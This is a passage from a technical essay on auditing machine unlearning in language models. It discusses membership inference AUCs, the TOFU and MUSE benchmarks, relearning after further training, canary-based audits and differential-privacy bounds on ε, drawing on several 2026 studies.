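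Membership is easier to detect when a model trains on the same data more than once. When Hayes and colleagues halved the dataset and trained a 44-million-parameter model on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times (Yu and colleagues used 2 to 10 epochs), so auditors have a better chance of detecting deleted fine-tuning data.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well membership inference attacks succeed and how well attacks that extract training text succeed. A failed membership inference attack is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot reproduce a document.

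Some newer attacks need far less computation. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes one that runs the text through a model only twice and trains no reference models. It focuses on tokens that the model predicts wrongly, where the evidence of membership is strongest. Such an attack gives the auditor a score for each document, but to bound ε, the auditor must also compare these scores with those of documents known to be absent from the model's training data.

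Several earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 after comparing training text with text written after the model's training ended. According to Hayes and colleagues, these results are unreliable because the two kinds of text differ in more than whether the model was trained on them.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found a similar problem in unlearning audits. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 records, 200 of which formed the forget set. To produce retrained models for comparison, they fine-tuned the same base models on only the other 800 records. They scored each record by dividing a model's error on it by the base model's error. For a retrained model, this score should not distinguish the forget set from other records not used in fine-tuning.

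On ArxivMIA, a set of scientific abstracts, the retrained models had an AUC of about 0.47, close to chance. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, the AUC was 0.12 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. An AUC far below 0.5 separates the groups just as well as one equally far above it, so these properly retrained models would have failed the test. This is probably because BookMIA takes its "unseen" excerpts from different books. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen excerpts from the same pool as the forget set, the AUC for Qwen rose to 0.52. They made this check after seeing the problem and did not repeat it for Llama.

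### Benchmarks with a single retrained model

TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on the full set, makes it unlearn some of the authors and compares it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Because the authors are invented, no other document should contain the same facts, which avoids the problem of repeated facts but makes the task easier than most real requests. MUSE, another benchmark, uses news articles and books.

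*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on both benchmarks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. None met all four of the paper's criteria: poor performance on the forget set, good performance on the retain set, resistance to attacks that recognise deleted data, and "auditability".

Auditability here means that the developer can separate the forget set from the retain set by measuring how much less likely each answer is under the unlearned model than under the original one. Tiwary and colleagues improve this separation by training the model directly on the gap, with a target average difference of 6 in log probability per token, which makes each token about 400 times less likely. Because the developer chose the size of the gap, a large gap shows that this training worked but is not evidence that the model resembles a retrained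 one.

The full system also still uses the original model to draft each answer, and rejects the draft if the unlearned model assigns it a much lower probability. It then drafts again without the rejected words. This may hide the deleted facts from users, but the original parameters and everything they contain remain on the company's servers.

Gulati and Wunder also found no successful method in their tests. To succeed, a method had to produce a single model with a membership-inference AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, a change in error similar to that from retraining, and little damage to other text. They tested seven strengths of a method that alternates gradient ascent with ordinary training. At four of them, the average AUC was within the limits, which would look like forgetting to anyone who checked only membership inference, but the cause was damage to the model. The model's *perplexity* on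 retained text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts, had risen at least 12-fold, and almost 50-million-fold in the worst case.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much knowledge from TOFU remains by training simple classifiers on the activations of the original and unlearned models, rather than by testing their answers. The models have up to 7 billion parameters. Like the benchmarks, the method produces a score that an auditor cannot convert into an ε.

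The Clopper-Pearson limits would leave ε_LB at zero with a single retrained model, or even with the three seeds that Gulati and Wunder used.

### When forgotten material comes back

A model may stop producing a text after unlearning and start producing it again after further training. Yu and colleagues list this "re-learning" among the common tests of language-model unlearning. They cite 2024 work by Hu and others on "jogging the memory" of unlearned models through harmless further training.

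Further training on data that do not depend on the forget set is a random function of the model, so by the post-processing rule it cannot increase the hockey-stick divergence between unlearned and retrained models. Relearning during such training can therefore be evidence that unlearning failed. If 30% of unlearned models produce a deleted passage afterward, and only 1% of retrained models do after the same training, ε must have been at least ln 30, or about 3.4, before the training began. For the same reason, a certificate for the unlearned model still holds after such training.

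The test needs the retrained models because further training can teach even them something about the deleted text. Gulati and Wunder trained their retrained models on 200 fresh records that were not in the forget set. The error on the forget set then moved 9% of the way back towards its value before deletion on ArxivMIA, and 5% on BookMIA. These models had never seen the forget set in fine-tuning, so the shift was not a return of hidden memories. In models from which nothing had been deleted, the same update raised the error on the forget set by 13% and 6% of the full effect of retraining, respectively.

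A large drop in performance right after unlearning is equally weak evidence that information is gone. Koloskova and colleagues found that accuracy recovered quickly after the noisy steps, and concluded from this that the steps had not completely erased the earlier training. Their certificate limits how much information from the forget set can return, but a heuristic method offers no such limit.

### Canaries in fine-tuning

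The audit of many deletions described earlier needs only one fine-tuning run if that run contains enough canaries. For example, the auditor invents 1,000 records, and the company fine-tunes on a random 500 of them and then unlearns those 500. The auditor compares the resulting model with the base model and guesses that the 500 records whose predictions improved most were included.

To refute a claim of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 at 95% confidence, the auditor needs 542 correct guesses out of 1,000 (54.2%). With 10,000 canaries, 51.3% is enough. Yu and colleagues' four rounds of fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter model took about a day on four H100 graphics processors, so a single run of this kind is affordable.

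Many canaries can make up for a weak attack. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.553 corresponds to about 54% correct guesses. That rate is slightly too low to rely on with 1,000 canaries, but more than high enough with 10,000. The attack that reached this AUC used 128 reference models, and one that uses fewer might do worse.

Canaries must be inserted before training, so an auditor cannot use them to settle a complaint about a model that already exists. The auditor must also keep the company from recognising the canaries, because the company could delete them more carefully than it handles real deletion requests. Finding no trace of the canaries is weak evidence that the model has unlearned real documents, which may be repeated or paraphrased elsewhere in the training data.

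### Auditing one stage

If a request concerns only fine-tuning data, the auditor can keep the base model fixed and repeat only the fine-tuning. At the speeds that Yu and colleagues report, fine-tuning 500 models on each side would take about 83 days on four H100s for a model with 1 billion parameters, and almost three years for one with 14 billion. With a perfect attack, refuting ε = 1 requires 12 models on each side, which would take two days for the smaller model and 24 days for the larger. These times exclude the unlearning itself.

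An audit of fine-tuning can support claims about that stage but not about the whole model, because it leaves out anything the base model learned in pretraining. In Gulati and Wunder's experiment, the records in the forget set were probably also in the pretraining data, in which case the retrained models had trained on the "deleted" text too, before fine-tuning.

A certificate for a single training stage covers the whole model only if the other stages did not use the forget set. When Koloskova and colleagues unlearned only the top layers of a classifier, the certificate covered the whole model because the frozen part was trained on public images. A developer could try the same with *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that many developers fine-tune instead of the full language model. But it is hard to establish that a frozen model pretrained on the web was not trained on the forget set.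 Adapters for large models also typically have millions of parameters, about as many as ViT-Tiny, where the noise needed for certification destroyed most of the accuracy.

### Smaller stand-in models

A developer could instead audit the same unlearning algorithm on a much smaller model, but the result may not hold for the larger one. Hayes and colleagues found that the AUC fell from 0.689 at 302 million parameters to 0.547 at 489 million, then rose to 0.654 at 604 million. They had expected roughly equal values because they scaled the training data with the size of the model. Tiwary and colleagues found that smaller models tend to forget too much and lose more of their other abilities.

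Comparisons between methods may transfer better from small models to large ones. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* reports similar trends for models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and for larger ones. Testing a small model can also reveal programming errors, such as missing noise, before the developer runs the same code at full size. If an algorithm's certificate covers models of every size, one failure on a small model refutes it, but passing the test at 1 billion parameters doesn't bound ε at 100 billion.
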